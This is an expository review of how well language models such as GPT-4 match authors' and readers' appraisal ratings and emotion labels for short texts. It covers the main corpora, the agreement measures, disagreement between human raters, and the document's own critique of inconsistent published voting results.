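# Language models as appraisers of emotion in text: how well they match human judgments, and how this varies with the kind of text

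## What do human appraisers contribute to emotion research?

Psychologists and computer scientists who study emotion in text want to know how the writer saw an event and what the writer felt about it, which writers often don't say. Researchers usually pay people to read the text and answer questions about it. These readers may be asked to name an emotion, such as anger or relief, or to rate from 1 to 5 how much influence the writer had over what happened. Researchers use the answers to test theories of emotion and to train and score software that detects emotion in writing. In recent years they have also put the same questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the models' answers with people's.

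Human appraisals take time and money, which is one reason to try language models. In *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models*, Zhan, Ong and Li (2023) trained two linguistics students to rate Reddit posts on 24 questions and explain each rating. Each post took them about half an hour. In *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022) paid £2,188 for 6,000 readings of event descriptions, most of them a sentence or two long.

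### Why one event can produce several emotions

Most of these questions come from appraisal theory, a family of theories in psychology. An appraisal is a person's evaluation of an event in terms of their own concerns, such as whether it is pleasant, whether they caused it, and whether they can do anything about it. Appraisal theorists hold that the emotion depends on this evaluation rather than on the event itself. Zhan and colleagues give the example of losing a job. Someone who blames their own avoidable mistakes may feel regret, someone who blames an unfair employer may feel anger, and someone who longed to leave a toxic workplace may feel relief.

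In 1985, Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth scored 15 emotions on six appraisal dimensions. Each dimension is a question about the situation, answered on a scale. In their table, which Troiano and colleagues reprint, anger and guilt are both unpleasant (0.85 and 0.60) but far apart on the person's own responsibility for the event (−0.94 for anger, 1.31 for guilt). Fear scores higher than anger on uncertainty (0.73 against −0.29). Shame and guilt have the same responsibility score and are about equally unpleasant, and crowdworkers also have trouble telling them apart.

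Klaus Scherer's version of the theory puts the appraisals in order. A person first checks whether the event matters to them, then what it is likely to lead to, then whether they can cope, and finally how it fits their own standards and those of the people around them. Ira Roseman, another appraisal theorist of the 1980s, dealt with surprise and relief among other emotions. The theorists have never agreed on one list of dimensions. Zhan and colleagues took 24 from a review of the whole literature, while Troiano and colleagues combined Scherer's questions with Smith and Ellsworth's to get 21. An average "over all appraisals" therefore covers different questions in different papers.

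### Three kinds of judgment about a text

In an invented example, a tenant writes: "My landlord rang to say he was selling the flat and I had to be out by June. By the weekend I had signed for a new place." The tenant had wanted to move for months and had half expected the sale, but mentions neither. The tenant and two readers might answer as follows, with numbers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Author | Reader A | Reader B |
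|---|---|---|---|
| The event was pleasant | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| I was able to influence what was going on | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| The event was sudden | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Somebody else's behaviour caused the event | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Emotion label | relief | fear | pride |
| Valence (unpleasant to pleasant feeling) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Arousal (calm to excited) | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The top four rows are appraisal ratings. Their wording follows Troiano and colleagues, who chose statements over questions because a question such as "Was it sudden?" may lead people to theorise about their behaviour after the fact. Readers imagine themselves in the writer's position and estimate how the writer would have answered.

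An emotion label is a category that the reader picks from a list. It is quick to give and easy to count, but it can only be right or wrong. Reader B got the label wrong despite coming within one point of the author on every appraisal. The choice of label also depends on the length of the list, since a reader whose only positive option was "joy" could not have chosen between pride and relief.

Valence and arousal scores describe the feeling itself, and some researchers add dominance, the sense of being in control. These scores clearly show that fear is nearer to anger than to joy, but they are less good at separating emotions that feel similar. *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (Hofmann, Troiano and Klinger, 2021) illustrates Smith and Ellsworth's objection with the choice between fight and flight, which depends largely on how much effort the person expects to need. None of the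 three scores measures that expectation.

Readers' judgments also depend on whose feeling they are asked to judge. Buechel and Hahn (2022), in *EmoBank*, asked one group of readers what the writer felt and another group what the text would make an average reader feel. The two questions can have different right answers. For example, a journalist may feel nothing when writing a headline about Italy beating France in a World Cup final, while a French reader may be miserable on reading it.

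### Asking the author and asking readers

Ratings can come from the author, who lived through the event and wrote about it, or from readers. Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, regard the author's ratings as the most accurate. To collect them, researchers need access to the author, which in practice means recruiting people, asking them to write something and giving them the questionnaire in the same sitting. They can't do this with a stranger's old tweet, so studies of social media nearly always rely on readers.

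The annotators in *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020) rated 1,001 event descriptions by other people and had no access to the writers' private states. Hofmann and colleagues tested how much this matters by having two annotators judge 210 of the same descriptions with the writer's emotion hidden, then again six months later with it shown. The annotators agreed with each other more the second time, and Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the description alone does not hold enough information. That is probably right, but higher agreement does not show that the judgments were more accurate. Two people who know that the writer felt guilty may both rely on what guilt is usually like, and the study had no ratings from the writers to check their judgments against.

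An author's own account also has weaknesses. Troiano and colleagues let people choose an event from any time in their lives, so some were reporting old memories, and the researchers could not be certain that every event had happened.

Some papers use the label "writer" for scores that come from readers. In EmoBank, for example, the "writer" scores are readers' guesses about the writer's emotions, with five guesses per sentence.

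### Elicited text and found text

People write elicited text because a researcher asks for it, and they write found text, such as forum posts or news stories, for their own purposes.

ISEAR, the oldest elicited collection still in wide use, comes from an international survey in which students recalled events that had aroused a given emotion. It has more than 7,000 descriptions under seven emotions, according to *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024). Troiano and colleagues used a similar method to build crowd-enVENT. Online workers completed the sentence "I felt … when/because …" for an emotion the researchers had chosen. Because so many wrote about passing exams or losing relatives, the researchers added a list of forbidden topics in later rounds. They then blanked out the emotion words and showed 1,200 of the 6,600 texts to five readers each. They acknowledge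 that the set-up is artificial.

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) is newer and has longer texts. Each participant answered a chatbot's questions about a recent emotional event. OpenAI's GPT-4o then assembled the answers into a story, keeping to the participant's own words as far as possible, and the participant corrected it. Because GPT-4o helped write them, the stories that other language models then appraise could be smoother and more complete than what people write unaided.

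Found text brings different problems. Zhan and colleagues built the CovidET-Appraisals corpus from 241 posts on a Reddit forum for support during the COVID-19 pandemic, and allowed the answer "not mentioned". On three of the 24 dimensions (fairness, social norms and the writer's own values), about 80% of the answers were "not mentioned". Context can be missing as well. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) showed readers single Reddit comments without the name of the forum or the author, and asked which emotions the writer was expressing.

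One way to get an author's own label from existing text is to hide an emotion word the author used. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) searched Reddit for phrases such as "I feel" or "I am" followed by an emotion word, then hid that word. Anyone who guesses the word is trying to match the author. The resulting corpus, EXPRESS, holds more than 33,000 posts, but it has no appraisal ratings and includes only posts whose writers named a feeling.

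The table lists the corpora that recur in research on language models. Lengths are averages in words or in tokens, which are roughly words. The lengths for ISEAR, GoEmotions and EmoBank come from Shu and colleagues.

| Corpus | Source | Length | Labels | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR | Elicited: student survey | 23 | One of 7 emotions | Authors |
| crowd-enVENT | Elicited: online workers | 20 | 21 appraisals (1–5); one of 12 emotions, or none | Authors; also five readers each for 1,200 texts |
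| CAREBench | Elicited: online workers, with GPT-4o | 95 | 22 appraisals (1–5); any number of emotions | Authors; also five readers each for 500 texts |
| CovidET-Appraisals | Found: Reddit posts | 176 | 24 appraisals (1–9); 7 emotions | Appraisals: two trained students, usually one per post |
| SemEval-2018 | Found: tweets | One tweet | Any of 11 emotions, or none | Crowd readers |
| GoEmotions | Found: Reddit comments | 13 (at most 30) | Any of 27 emotions, or neutral | Three or five readers |
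| EmoBank | Found: sentences from news, blogs, fiction, letters and other genres | 15 | Valence, arousal, dominance (1–5) | Five readers for each perspective |
| EXPRESS | Found: Reddit posts | 259 | 251 emotion words | Authors, in the post itself |

Of the corpora here, only crowd-enVENT and CAREBench have authors and readers answer the same appraisal questions, and both consist of elicited text. None has authors' appraisals of their own tweets or Reddit posts. The kind of text, the list of labels and the people who labelled it all change together from one corpus to another. If a model does worse on GoEmotions than on crowd-enVENT, the cause could be the informal writing, the 27 emotions or the switch from authors to readers.

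Researchers also select the found text they use, so it isn't a raw sample of what people post. Demszky and colleagues dropped forums with a lot of offensive language, limited comments to 30 tokens and reduced the share of the most common emotions. Admiration still appeared 30 times as often as grief. Troiano and colleagues commissioned their text instead, so they could request 550 descriptions for most emotions.

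### How researchers measure agreement

For ratings on a scale, the commonest measure in this field is root mean squared error, or RMSE. It is the typical distance between two sets of ratings, and lower is better:

RMSE = √( sum of squared differences ÷ number of ratings )

On the four appraisals of the tenant's story, reader A differs from the author by 2, 2, 1 and 0 points. The squared differences add up to 9 and average 2.25, so reader A's RMSE is the square root of 2.25, or 1.5. Reader B is one point off each time and has an RMSE of 1.0. The average of the two readers' ratings (2.5, 3.5, 4 and 4.5) has an RMSE of 0.97, slightly better than either reader alone. On control, one reader guessed too low and the other too high, so their errors partly cancel. Both rated the event as less pleasant than the author did, and averaging does not remove an error that all readers share.

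RMSE favours cautious answers near the middle of the scale, because squaring gives large misses more weight. In the same example, someone who answered 3 to all four questions without reading the text would have an RMSE of 1.22, lower than reader A's. RMSE also depends on the scale, since an error of one point is a quarter of the range from 1 to 5 but only an eighth of the range from 1 to 9. Sun and colleagues avoid this second problem by reporting a normalised RMSE, which is not comparable with the raw figures in other papers.

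Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. A reader who rates every event one point lower than the author did has a perfect correlation with the author but an RMSE of 1. When a study reports both measures, we can distinguish readers who misjudge events from those who only use the scale differently.

Labels need other measures. The F1 score for one category combines two kinds of error, texts wrongly given the label and texts that should have had it:

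F1 = hits ÷ ( hits + half of all errors )

Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all categories. If 90 of 100 comments express admiration and 10 express grief, a model that always answers "admiration" is right 90% of the time. Its F1 is 0.95 for admiration and 0 for grief, so its macro-F1 is only 0.47. Because rare emotions count as much as common ones, macro-F1 is a strict measure on a corpus as unbalanced as GoEmotions.

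Cohen's kappa deals with agreement by luck between two people:

kappa = ( observed agreement − chance agreement ) ÷ ( 1 − chance agreement )

Suppose two readers sort the 100 comments into "grief" and "not grief", each uses "grief" ten times, and they agree on 90 comments. Because the labels are so uneven, they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90%. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement. It can handle missing answers and any number of readers, and it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Zhan and colleagues use it for their ratings from 1 to 9. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

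### Four jobs for a model

A researcher who wants a language model to take over this work has to decide which human answer the model should give. The author rated the tenant's influence over events 4, while reader A rated it 2 and reader B rated it 5.

The model could stand in for one reader, as a single hired annotator does, like the one who rated most of the CovidET-Appraisals posts. It would then have to differ from other readers about as much as they differ from one another, and on this question a 2 or a 5 would be equally acceptable.

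A language model could stand in for a panel's average rating, which is 3.5 in this example. Most published scores measure agreement with an aggregated label of this kind, either an average or a majority vote. Buechel and Hahn average up to five ratings per sentence. Ruder and colleagues compare both individual readers and the majority vote of five readers with the writer's own label, and report the two results separately.

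Predicting the author's own rating of 4 is a different task, because the author knows things the text leaves out. The tenant's two sentences don't mention the wish to move. Without knowing about that wish, a model could match every reader's pleasantness rating and still be wrong about the tenant, as the readers were.

The last task is to reproduce the panel's spread of opinion, in which one competent reader saw the tenant as helpless and another saw the tenant as capable. Because a single answer cannot show this spread, Sun and colleagues draw many answers from a model for the same story and compare them with the five readers' ratings. They check whether the averages match, whether the answers are as widely scattered, and how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the readers'. A model that gave 3.5 every time would match the panel's average without showing any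 of its disagreement.

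## How far do human appraisers agree, and whose judgment is the benchmark?

Researchers usually test a language model by how often its answers match people's. Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, point out that this test assumes the human answers are valid, and that two experts may disagree about what a psychological term means. Readers of emotional texts often disagree, so a model's score can change a lot depending on whose answers count as correct.

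### Readers and authors of the same descriptions

In crowd-enVENT, authors and readers answered the same questions about 1,200 short event descriptions. Troiano and colleagues compared each author's answers with those of the text's five readers, and the readers' answers with one another.

| Pair | Same emotion label | Typical difference in appraisal ratings (RMSE, scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
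| Two readers | 52% | 1.48 |
| Author and reader | 50% | 1.57 |

With 13 options, random guesses would match about 8% of the time. Readers did much better, but two of them still chose different labels for almost half the texts. A gap of 1.5 points is also wide on a 1-to-5 scale.

Troiano and colleagues conclude that the readers' ratings are reliable, partly because they were almost as close to the author's ratings as to each other. But the ratings differed widely in both comparisons, and two readers agreed at least as well as an author and a reader did on all 21 appraisals. The difference was greatest on whether the author had tried to put the event out of mind, which a reader can rarely tell from a sentence or two.

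Some appraisals are much easier to judge than others. The majority vote of the five readers was typically 1.10 points from the author's rating on pleasantness, but 1.77 points away on whether the event broke laws or social norms. Hofmann and colleagues found that agreement varied similarly across seven yes-or-no questions. Without seeing the writer's emotion, their two annotators reached a kappa of 0.87 on pleasantness but only 0.30 on whether the writer wanted to give the event further attention. The average kappa was 0.55, rising to 0.68 when the annotators could see the emotion. Most of the gain came from attention and certainty, while agreement about control fell slightly.

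Readers' backgrounds made little difference to agreement in crowd-enVENT. Pairs of women chose the same emotion 55% of the time and pairs of men 49%. Readers who said they had lived through something similar matched the author's appraisals no better than other readers did (RMSE 1.60 against 1.58).

Even when all five readers agreed, they could be wrong about the author. One person wrote "That I put together a funeral service for my Aunt" as an example of pride, and another described breaking up with a partner and reported no emotion. In both cases, all five readers chose sadness. For a text about going into hospital, all five correctly chose fear, but their appraisal ratings were about two points from the author's, probably because the author didn't mention the reason for going.

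### How GoEmotions got its labels

With Reddit comments, researchers can compare only readers' judgments. For GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues hired 82 raters, all native English speakers from India, to label about 58,000 comments. Three raters labeled each comment. If no two of them chose the same emotion, two more raters labeled it.

Raters worked from written definitions and a few example comments for each of the 27 emotions. They could choose several emotions, but only ones they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed. Otherwise, they chose "neutral". At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, and at least three did for 31%. The 94% figure is inflated because the hardest comments went to five raters instead of three and each rater could choose more than one label.

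For their own experiments, Demszky and colleagues deleted every label that only one rater had chosen, which left 93% of the comments with at least one label. A model tested on this version is never scored on comments for which no two raters chose the same label. If one perceptive rater noticed embarrassment and the others missed it, a model that also answers "embarrassment" is marked wrong. Demszky and colleagues released all the individual ratings, so other researchers can study what the filter removed.

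Agreement varied enormously between emotions. Demszky and colleagues drew two ratings at random for each comment and calculated kappa for each emotion.

| Emotion | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.749 |
| Love | 0.555 |
| Fear | 0.394 |
| Anger | 0.307 |
| Annoyance | 0.192 |
| Nervousness | 0.144 |
| Grief | 0.095 |

People expressing gratitude on Reddit tend to write "thanks", which helps raters agree. Grief and nervousness have fewer telltale words, and Demszky and colleagues suggest that such emotions may need more context than their raters had. After two pilot rounds, the researchers also improved agreement by dropping boredom, calmness and three other categories that raters had seldom chosen or had found hard to agree on.

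The raters' nationality may matter too. Demszky and colleagues cite research in which Indian and American speakers of English judged emotions along largely the same dimensions, but they still say the raters' background probably affects the labels. No group of American raters labelled the same comments, so the size of any effect is unknown.

### Why readers of the same text disagree

A low kappa doesn't show what the readers disagreed about. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, looked for the reasons in individual annotators' records. Three research assistants read Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, then labeled each of its 1,677 roughly sentence-length units with up to three of eight emotions. Alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, which would make the labels unusable by the usual guidelines. Agreement was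 this low even though all three assistants were women in their mid-twenties, native speakers of English and members of the same research group.

Öhman and colleagues found three patterns in these labels and looked for related ones in two larger datasets, GoEmotions and the English part of BRIGHTER, a multilingual collection from 2025. For the English part, 5 to 30 people rated each of 5,655 texts for six emotions.

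Some of the disagreement came from overlapping categories. Annotators 1 and 3, who labelled most of the book, put the same emotion first for 42% of the units but had at least one label in common for 62%. When annotator 1 chose anger, annotator 3 chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. When annotator 1 chose fear, annotator 3 was about one and a half times as likely as usual to choose anticipation, but each of them combined those two labels less often than chance would predict. They seem to have read the same passages as either danger or expectation. Categories also overlapped in BRIGHTER, where individual raters combined happiness with social warmth 2.5 times as often as chance would predict.

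Annotators also drew the boundaries between emotions in different places. Annotator 1 never gave anger and joy to the same unit, while annotator 3 did so more often than expected by chance. The Hemingway data can't show whether this is simply because annotator 3 used more labels. GoEmotions makes it possible to check for this effect because its records identify each rater. Its raters ranged from about 0.2 fewer labels per comment to almost 2 more than other people reading the same comments, although the top figure comes from one unusual person. Even after Öhman and colleagues adjusted for how many labels each rater used, a rater might merge one pair of neighbouring emotions and keep another pair apart. The pairs they examined included anger with annoyance and joy with excitement.

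Sparse or missing annotation can also look like disagreement. Annotator 2 labelled only 184 of the 1,677 units. Annotators 1 and 2 had a macro-F1 of 0.08 across the whole book, but 0.39 on those 184 units, so most of their apparent disagreement came from units that only one of them had labelled. The 0.39 is probably too high as an estimate for the whole book, because annotator 2 apparently labelled the clearer passages. Annotators 1 and 3 also agreed better on those units (0.49, up from 0.38). In GoEmotions, some raters never used the "very unclear" button, while one used it for about an eighth of their comments. Researchers who count blanks and "very unclear" responses as "no emotion" record disagreements that the raters did not express.

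BRIGHTER's raters scored each emotion from 0 to 3, so Öhman and colleagues could also separate disagreement over whether an emotion was present from disagreement over its strength. They measured the first with a score that is 0 when all raters agree and 1 when they split evenly. It averaged 0.22 for anger and 0.46 for fear or anxiety, so the choice of readers matters more for a yes-or-no label of fear than for one of anger. Among raters who saw an emotion, disagreement about its strength was similar for all six emotions, with average differences of 17% to 22% of the available range. The two measures have different units, so we can't tell from them which kind of disagreement is larger.

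These are all patterns in existing records, and Öhman and colleagues do not call them causes. For example, choosing one emotion may have made a related one come to mind, but nobody varied the order of the labels to test this. The patterns still show why a single agreement score is a poor guide to quality, since it combines disagreements between fear and anticipation, which may reflect the passage, with blanks, which usually reflect the annotator.

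### One label or the full range of answers?

Most researchers score models against one aggregated label, and they have good reasons to. Some readers are tired, careless or confused by the instructions, and a vote or an average reduces the effect of their mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls this kind of disagreement noise and recommends finding and fixing its source. A single label also lets research teams compare their models directly, and it gives a psychologist the one anger score they need for each diary entry.

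Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts assuming a single right answer when people nearly all agree, for instance on whether a picture contains a bird, but objects to assuming one in other cases. Her term "human label variation" covers plausible differences between careful annotators' labels, which arise because the text is ambiguous, the reader is unsure or several answers are correct. She avoids "disagreement" because it implies that someone is wrong.

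Perspectivism is the view that researchers should keep these different answers and learn from them. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which researchers collect several perspectives during annotation, from a strong form, in which the model's output must also represent them. Current language models have trouble with the strong form when they must reproduce the spread of readers' answers.

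A majority label can hide disagreement among readers and differ from what the writer felt. Suppose that five people read the tenant's message about losing one flat and finding another, and that three choose fear and two choose relief. A model that predicts majority labels perfectly will answer "fear" and agree with 60% of the readers, which is the most any single answer could achieve. The readers agree with one another even less, since only four of the ten possible pairs chose the same label. The tenant actually felt relief, so the two readers in the minority were right.

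Outvoted readers may also share a background. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe research in which aggregated labels matched white annotators' judgments more closely than those of other annotators. They argue that a member of the community a text is about may understand it better than the majority, and that a vote would treat this person's answer as an error.

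Keeping every answer also keeps the careless ones. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that perspectivist methods will have limited use until researchers can check quality without discarding disagreement. One option is to add a few items so clear that any attentive person should get them right. Hashimoto, Bernstein and colleagues instead separate stable opinions from noise by checking how consistent each annotator is with their own earlier answers. For appraisals, this would mean asking some readers to rate the same story twice. A reader who rates the tenant's control as 2 both times probably has a view, while one who answers 2 and then 5 may have been guessing.

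Researchers also rarely know enough about the readers to explain why they differ. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites a survey that found few datasets with information about their annotators. Even demographic information may not be enough. Fleisig and colleagues report that gender and education did little to predict disagreement about hate speech in several studies, though race did predict it in one of them. Gender differences in crowd-enVENT were also small.

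Plank found that most papers introducing new methods for learning from varied labels still tested their models against the majority label. One alternative is a "soft label", which records the share of readers who chose each emotion. For the tenant's message it would be 60% fear and 40% relief, and a model would score well by giving similar probabilities. Öhman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models trained on single labels could score higher on F1, while models trained on soft labels gave probabilities closer to the spread of human choices.

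Soft labels also lose information. In an example from Öhman and colleagues, one of three annotators chooses fear and anticipation, one chooses fear and one chooses "no emotion". In another case, two choose fear and one chooses anticipation. Both cases produce the same vote shares, two thirds for fear and one third for anticipation, but an annotator saw both emotions in the text only in the first case.

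The perspectivist case is strongest when the research question is about readers, such as how a message comes across. If a third of readers find the message frightening, that is part of the answer. The case is weaker when the question is what the author felt, because that does not depend on what readers think. When readers disagree about it, some of them are wrong, and their disagreement shows how little the text reveals about the author's feelings.

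### What noisy labels do to a model's score

Errors in the human labels limit the score that even a perfect model can reach. Suppose each text has one correct label, the author's, and readers choose between two options. If each reader is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five readers will be right about 84% of the time, because at least three of them have to be wrong for the vote to go wrong.

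| Who answers | Matches the author | Matches the majority of five readers | Matches one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another reader | 70% | 63% | 58% |
| Model that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Majority of another five readers | 84% | 73% | 63% |
| Model that is always right | 100% | 84% | 70% |

The model that is always right scores only 84% against the majority label and 70% against one reader, because it is marked wrong whenever the majority or the reader is wrong. On every comparison, the model that is right 80% of the time scores higher than a single reader but lower than a panel of five. A study could therefore accurately report either that it outperforms human readers or that it falls short of them.

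The same model agrees with a reader 62% of the time, although two readers agree only 58% of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found in a large set of simulations that models can exceed the agreement between annotators, especially when the annotators are noisy. People often treat this agreement as the most that a model could achieve, but the real limit depends on how often the benchmark labels are wrong, which researchers seldom know.

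Troiano and colleagues saw something similar with real texts. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on 4,860 event descriptions with the writers' own answers, then tested it on the 1,200 texts that people had also read. RoBERTa came closer than the readers' majority vote to the writers' appraisal ratings (RMSE 1.40 against 1.46) and emotion labels (macro-F1 0.59 against 0.56). RoBERTa had an advantage because it had learned from thousands of writers how they tend to use the scales, while the readers had only the text and the instructions. The readers were still clearly better on pleasantness (RMSE 1.10 against 1.30).

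A majority vote is also a poor way to combine ratings, because it ignores how far apart the answers are. Troiano and colleagues chose it to avoid flattening the differences between appraisals, and did not report results for the readers' average. Their two pairwise figures allow a rough estimate. The squared error of an average equals the squared error of a typical single reader minus the variance of the readers' answers, and for five readers that variance is 0.4 times the squared difference between two of them:

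RMSE of the average ≈ √( 1.57² − 0.4 × 1.48² ) ≈ 1.26

If this is about right, RoBERTa had a lower error than the typical single reader (1.57) and the majority vote (1.46), but would have had a higher error than the readers' average (1.26). Averaging more readers would help only a little. With an unlimited number, the multiplier would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 and the estimated error would fall to about 1.17, which is the error that readers share.

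The same figures give a rough idea of the noise in a benchmark made from readers' ratings. A model that perfectly predicted the average rating of an unlimited panel would still have an RMSE of about 1.05 against one reader and about 0.47 against the average of five. Models tested on CovidET-Appraisals are mostly scored against a single reader's ratings, so averaging doesn't reduce the noise, but these RMSE values don't apply directly because that dataset uses a scale from 1 to 9.

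These limits hold when readers' mistakes are random, because a model can't predict random mistakes. But it can learn mistakes that readers share. If it answers "sadness" for the aunt's funeral, it matches all five readers but not the author, who was proud. A low score can also understate how well a model judges emotion, since people shown both labels have sometimes preferred the model's to the recorded human one.

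## How well do models rate appraisals in events people were asked to describe?

Two large projects have compared language models' appraisal ratings with the writers' own. Ruder and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the short descriptions in crowd-enVENT, and Sun and colleagues tested six models on the longer stories in CAREBench. In both, the better models' ratings were slightly closer to the writer's than a typical single reader's were. A panel of readers is harder to beat, and some of the published figures on panels are inconsistent.

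### Early tests and invented scenarios

The first studies of GPT models, in 2023, gave mixed results. According to Ruder and colleagues, Tak and Gratch's *Is GPT a Computational Model of Emotion?* found that the models' appraisals agreed well with people's, but that they had trouble predicting how strong an emotion would be and how the person would cope. In *Investigating Large Language Models’ Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory*, Yongsatianchot, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella gave models a psychological questionnaire about stress. The models' answers resembled people's in how appraisals and coping changed over time, but did not differ along key appraisal dimensions in the way theory and human data predicted.

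Some later researchers invented scenarios to change one appraisal at a time. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, wrote 432 versions of stories in which each of two people can cooperate or betray the other. They varied the outcome, whether the main character thought it fair, and whom the character held responsible. Four models choosing from six emotions picked the one that appraisal theory predicts in 52% to 58% of cases, compared with 17% for random guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 55.6%, slightly below the small open model Gemma 7B at 57.9%. When the models rated the strength of each emotion, their answers depended on the outcome and on fairness but hardly at all on responsibility. Because the correct answers came from theory, a model could be marked wrong for an answer that most people in that situation would give.

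*Emotionally Aligned?* (Hota, Zhang and Jokinen, 2026) used answers from 106 people who read 11 short stories, but it asked about emotions, not appraisals. For anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, GPT-4o's ratings of emotional strength explained 61% of the variation in people's ratings. When GPT-4o had to choose a single emotion, its choices explained none of the variation in people's choices. Only four of the stories targeted these emotions, so a few unusual answers could change either figure a lot.

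### GPT-4 on short descriptions

Ruder and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Their prompt told the model that it was an expert in human psychology, listed the 21 appraisal statements from crowd-enVENT, and asked for a whole number from 1 to 5 for each, without any worked examples. In one description, a shop worker complains about customers who demand to see the manager over simple problems, and the word for the resulting feeling is blanked out. The human readers in crowd-enVENT had worked from the same masked texts, so GPT-4 had no more information about the events than they did.

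Ruder and colleagues first checked whether GPT-4 gave the same answers when asked again. They ran 108 of the descriptions five times and compared every pair of runs. Two runs typically differed by 0.61 points, whereas two human readers of the same text typically differ by 1.48. The correlation between runs averaged 0.87, ranging from 0.67 for whether the person had to pay attention to 0.97 for pleasantness. Runs typically differed by 0.65 points on attention, close to the overall figure, so the correlation there is probably low because GPT-4 gave most events similar attention ratings.

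The main test compared GPT-4's ratings with the writers' own ratings on all 1,200 descriptions that human readers also rated. When GPT-4 rated each statement once, its typical error was 1.45 points, against 1.57 for a single reader. GPT-4 had the lower error on all 21 statements, though sometimes only slightly. The table shows some of the statements, from easiest to hardest for GPT-4.

| What the statement is about | GPT-4 (RMSE) | One reader (RMSE) |
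|---|---|---|
| Breaking laws or social norms | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| Pleasantness | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Expecting positive consequences | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Own responsibility | 1.34 | 1.45 |
| Own control | 1.44 | 1.56 |
| Need for an immediate response | 1.56 | 1.76 |
| Anticipating the consequences | 1.60 | 1.69 |
| Other people's control | 1.61 | 1.63 |
| Accepting the consequences | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Average of all 21 | 1.45 | 1.57 |

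Much the same statements were hard for both people and GPT-4 to rate. A sentence or two usually makes clear whether an event was pleasant, but seldom whether the writer expected to live easily with its consequences. The good result on laws and norms may be less impressive than it looks, because if most of the events broke no rules, a rater could do well by answering 1 nearly every time. Ruder and colleagues don't report correlations between GPT-4's ratings and the writers' own, which would show whether GPT-4 identified the events that did break rules.

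GPT-4 was still slightly less accurate than the RoBERTa model that Troiano and colleagues had trained on authors' ratings (1.40).

GPT-4's lead over single readers also depended on the prompt. In a second experiment, Ruder and colleagues added a question asking how confident the model was in its ratings. The average error of a single GPT-4 rating rose by 0.16 to 1.61, slightly worse than a human reader's. That increase was larger than GPT-4's original lead of 0.12. The researchers suspect that more complicated prompts lead to worse ratings.

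### Why five readers can beat GPT-4 when one reader can't

In the second experiment, Ruder and colleagues collected five GPT-4 ratings for every statement and used the most common one. They did the same with the five human readers' ratings. This reversed the result, and the readers had a lower error (0.99) than GPT-4 (1.12).

Pooling answers from five readers should help more than pooling five runs of GPT-4. The readers make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel, whereas GPT-4 mostly repeats the same mistake from run to run.

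The earlier estimate for the average of five readers was 1.26. The same formula gives the error for the average of five GPT-4 runs with the original prompt:

√( 1.45² − 0.4 × 0.61² ) ≈ 1.40

Averaging should therefore reduce the readers' error by about 0.31 points and GPT-4's by only 0.05, which is enough to make the readers more accurate than GPT-4. The reversal is believable, but the reported reductions in error are much larger than these estimates.

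### The reported gain from voting is too large

GPT-4's error fell from 1.61 for single ratings to 1.12 for the majority vote, so its squared error fell by 1.34, from 2.59 to 1.25. Averaging can remove only the variance between runs, which is half the squared difference between two runs, or 0.61² ÷ 2 ≈ 0.19. The other 2.4 of the squared error is common to all runs, so averaging even an unlimited number of them would lower the error only to about 1.55.

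A majority vote is not an average, and it can do better if the most common answer tends to be the right one. But it has limits too, and pleasantness shows them clearly. Two runs typically differed by 0.38 points on pleasantness. The vote always chooses a rating that at least one run gave, so it should typically be no further than about 0.38 from a single run. Single runs had an error of 1.15. Even if every change the vote made went straight towards the author's rating, the error could not fall below about 0.77:

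1.15 − 0.38 = 0.77

Ruder and colleagues report 0.59. The reported errors for unpleasantness and for breaking laws or norms are also below the limits calculated this way.

One possible explanation is that the runs varied more in the second experiment, since the consistency figures come from only 108 descriptions and from the prompt without the confidence question. However, averaging would produce the reported gain only if two runs differed by about 1.8 points, which is more than two human readers differ. Only 9% of GPT-4's votes needed a tie-break, compared with 22% of the readers' votes, which suggests that its runs differed less than the readers did.

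The readers' result has a similar problem, and this one can be checked against a published figure. Troiano and colleagues found an error of 1.46 for the majority vote of the same five readers on the same 1,200 texts, whereas Ruder and colleagues report 0.99. The two papers agree on the error of a single reader (1.57), so the difference must come from how they combined or scored the votes. Tie-breaking is unlikely to explain it, because Ruder and colleagues still got 1.06 when they broke ties by confidence, much as Troiano and colleagues had done.

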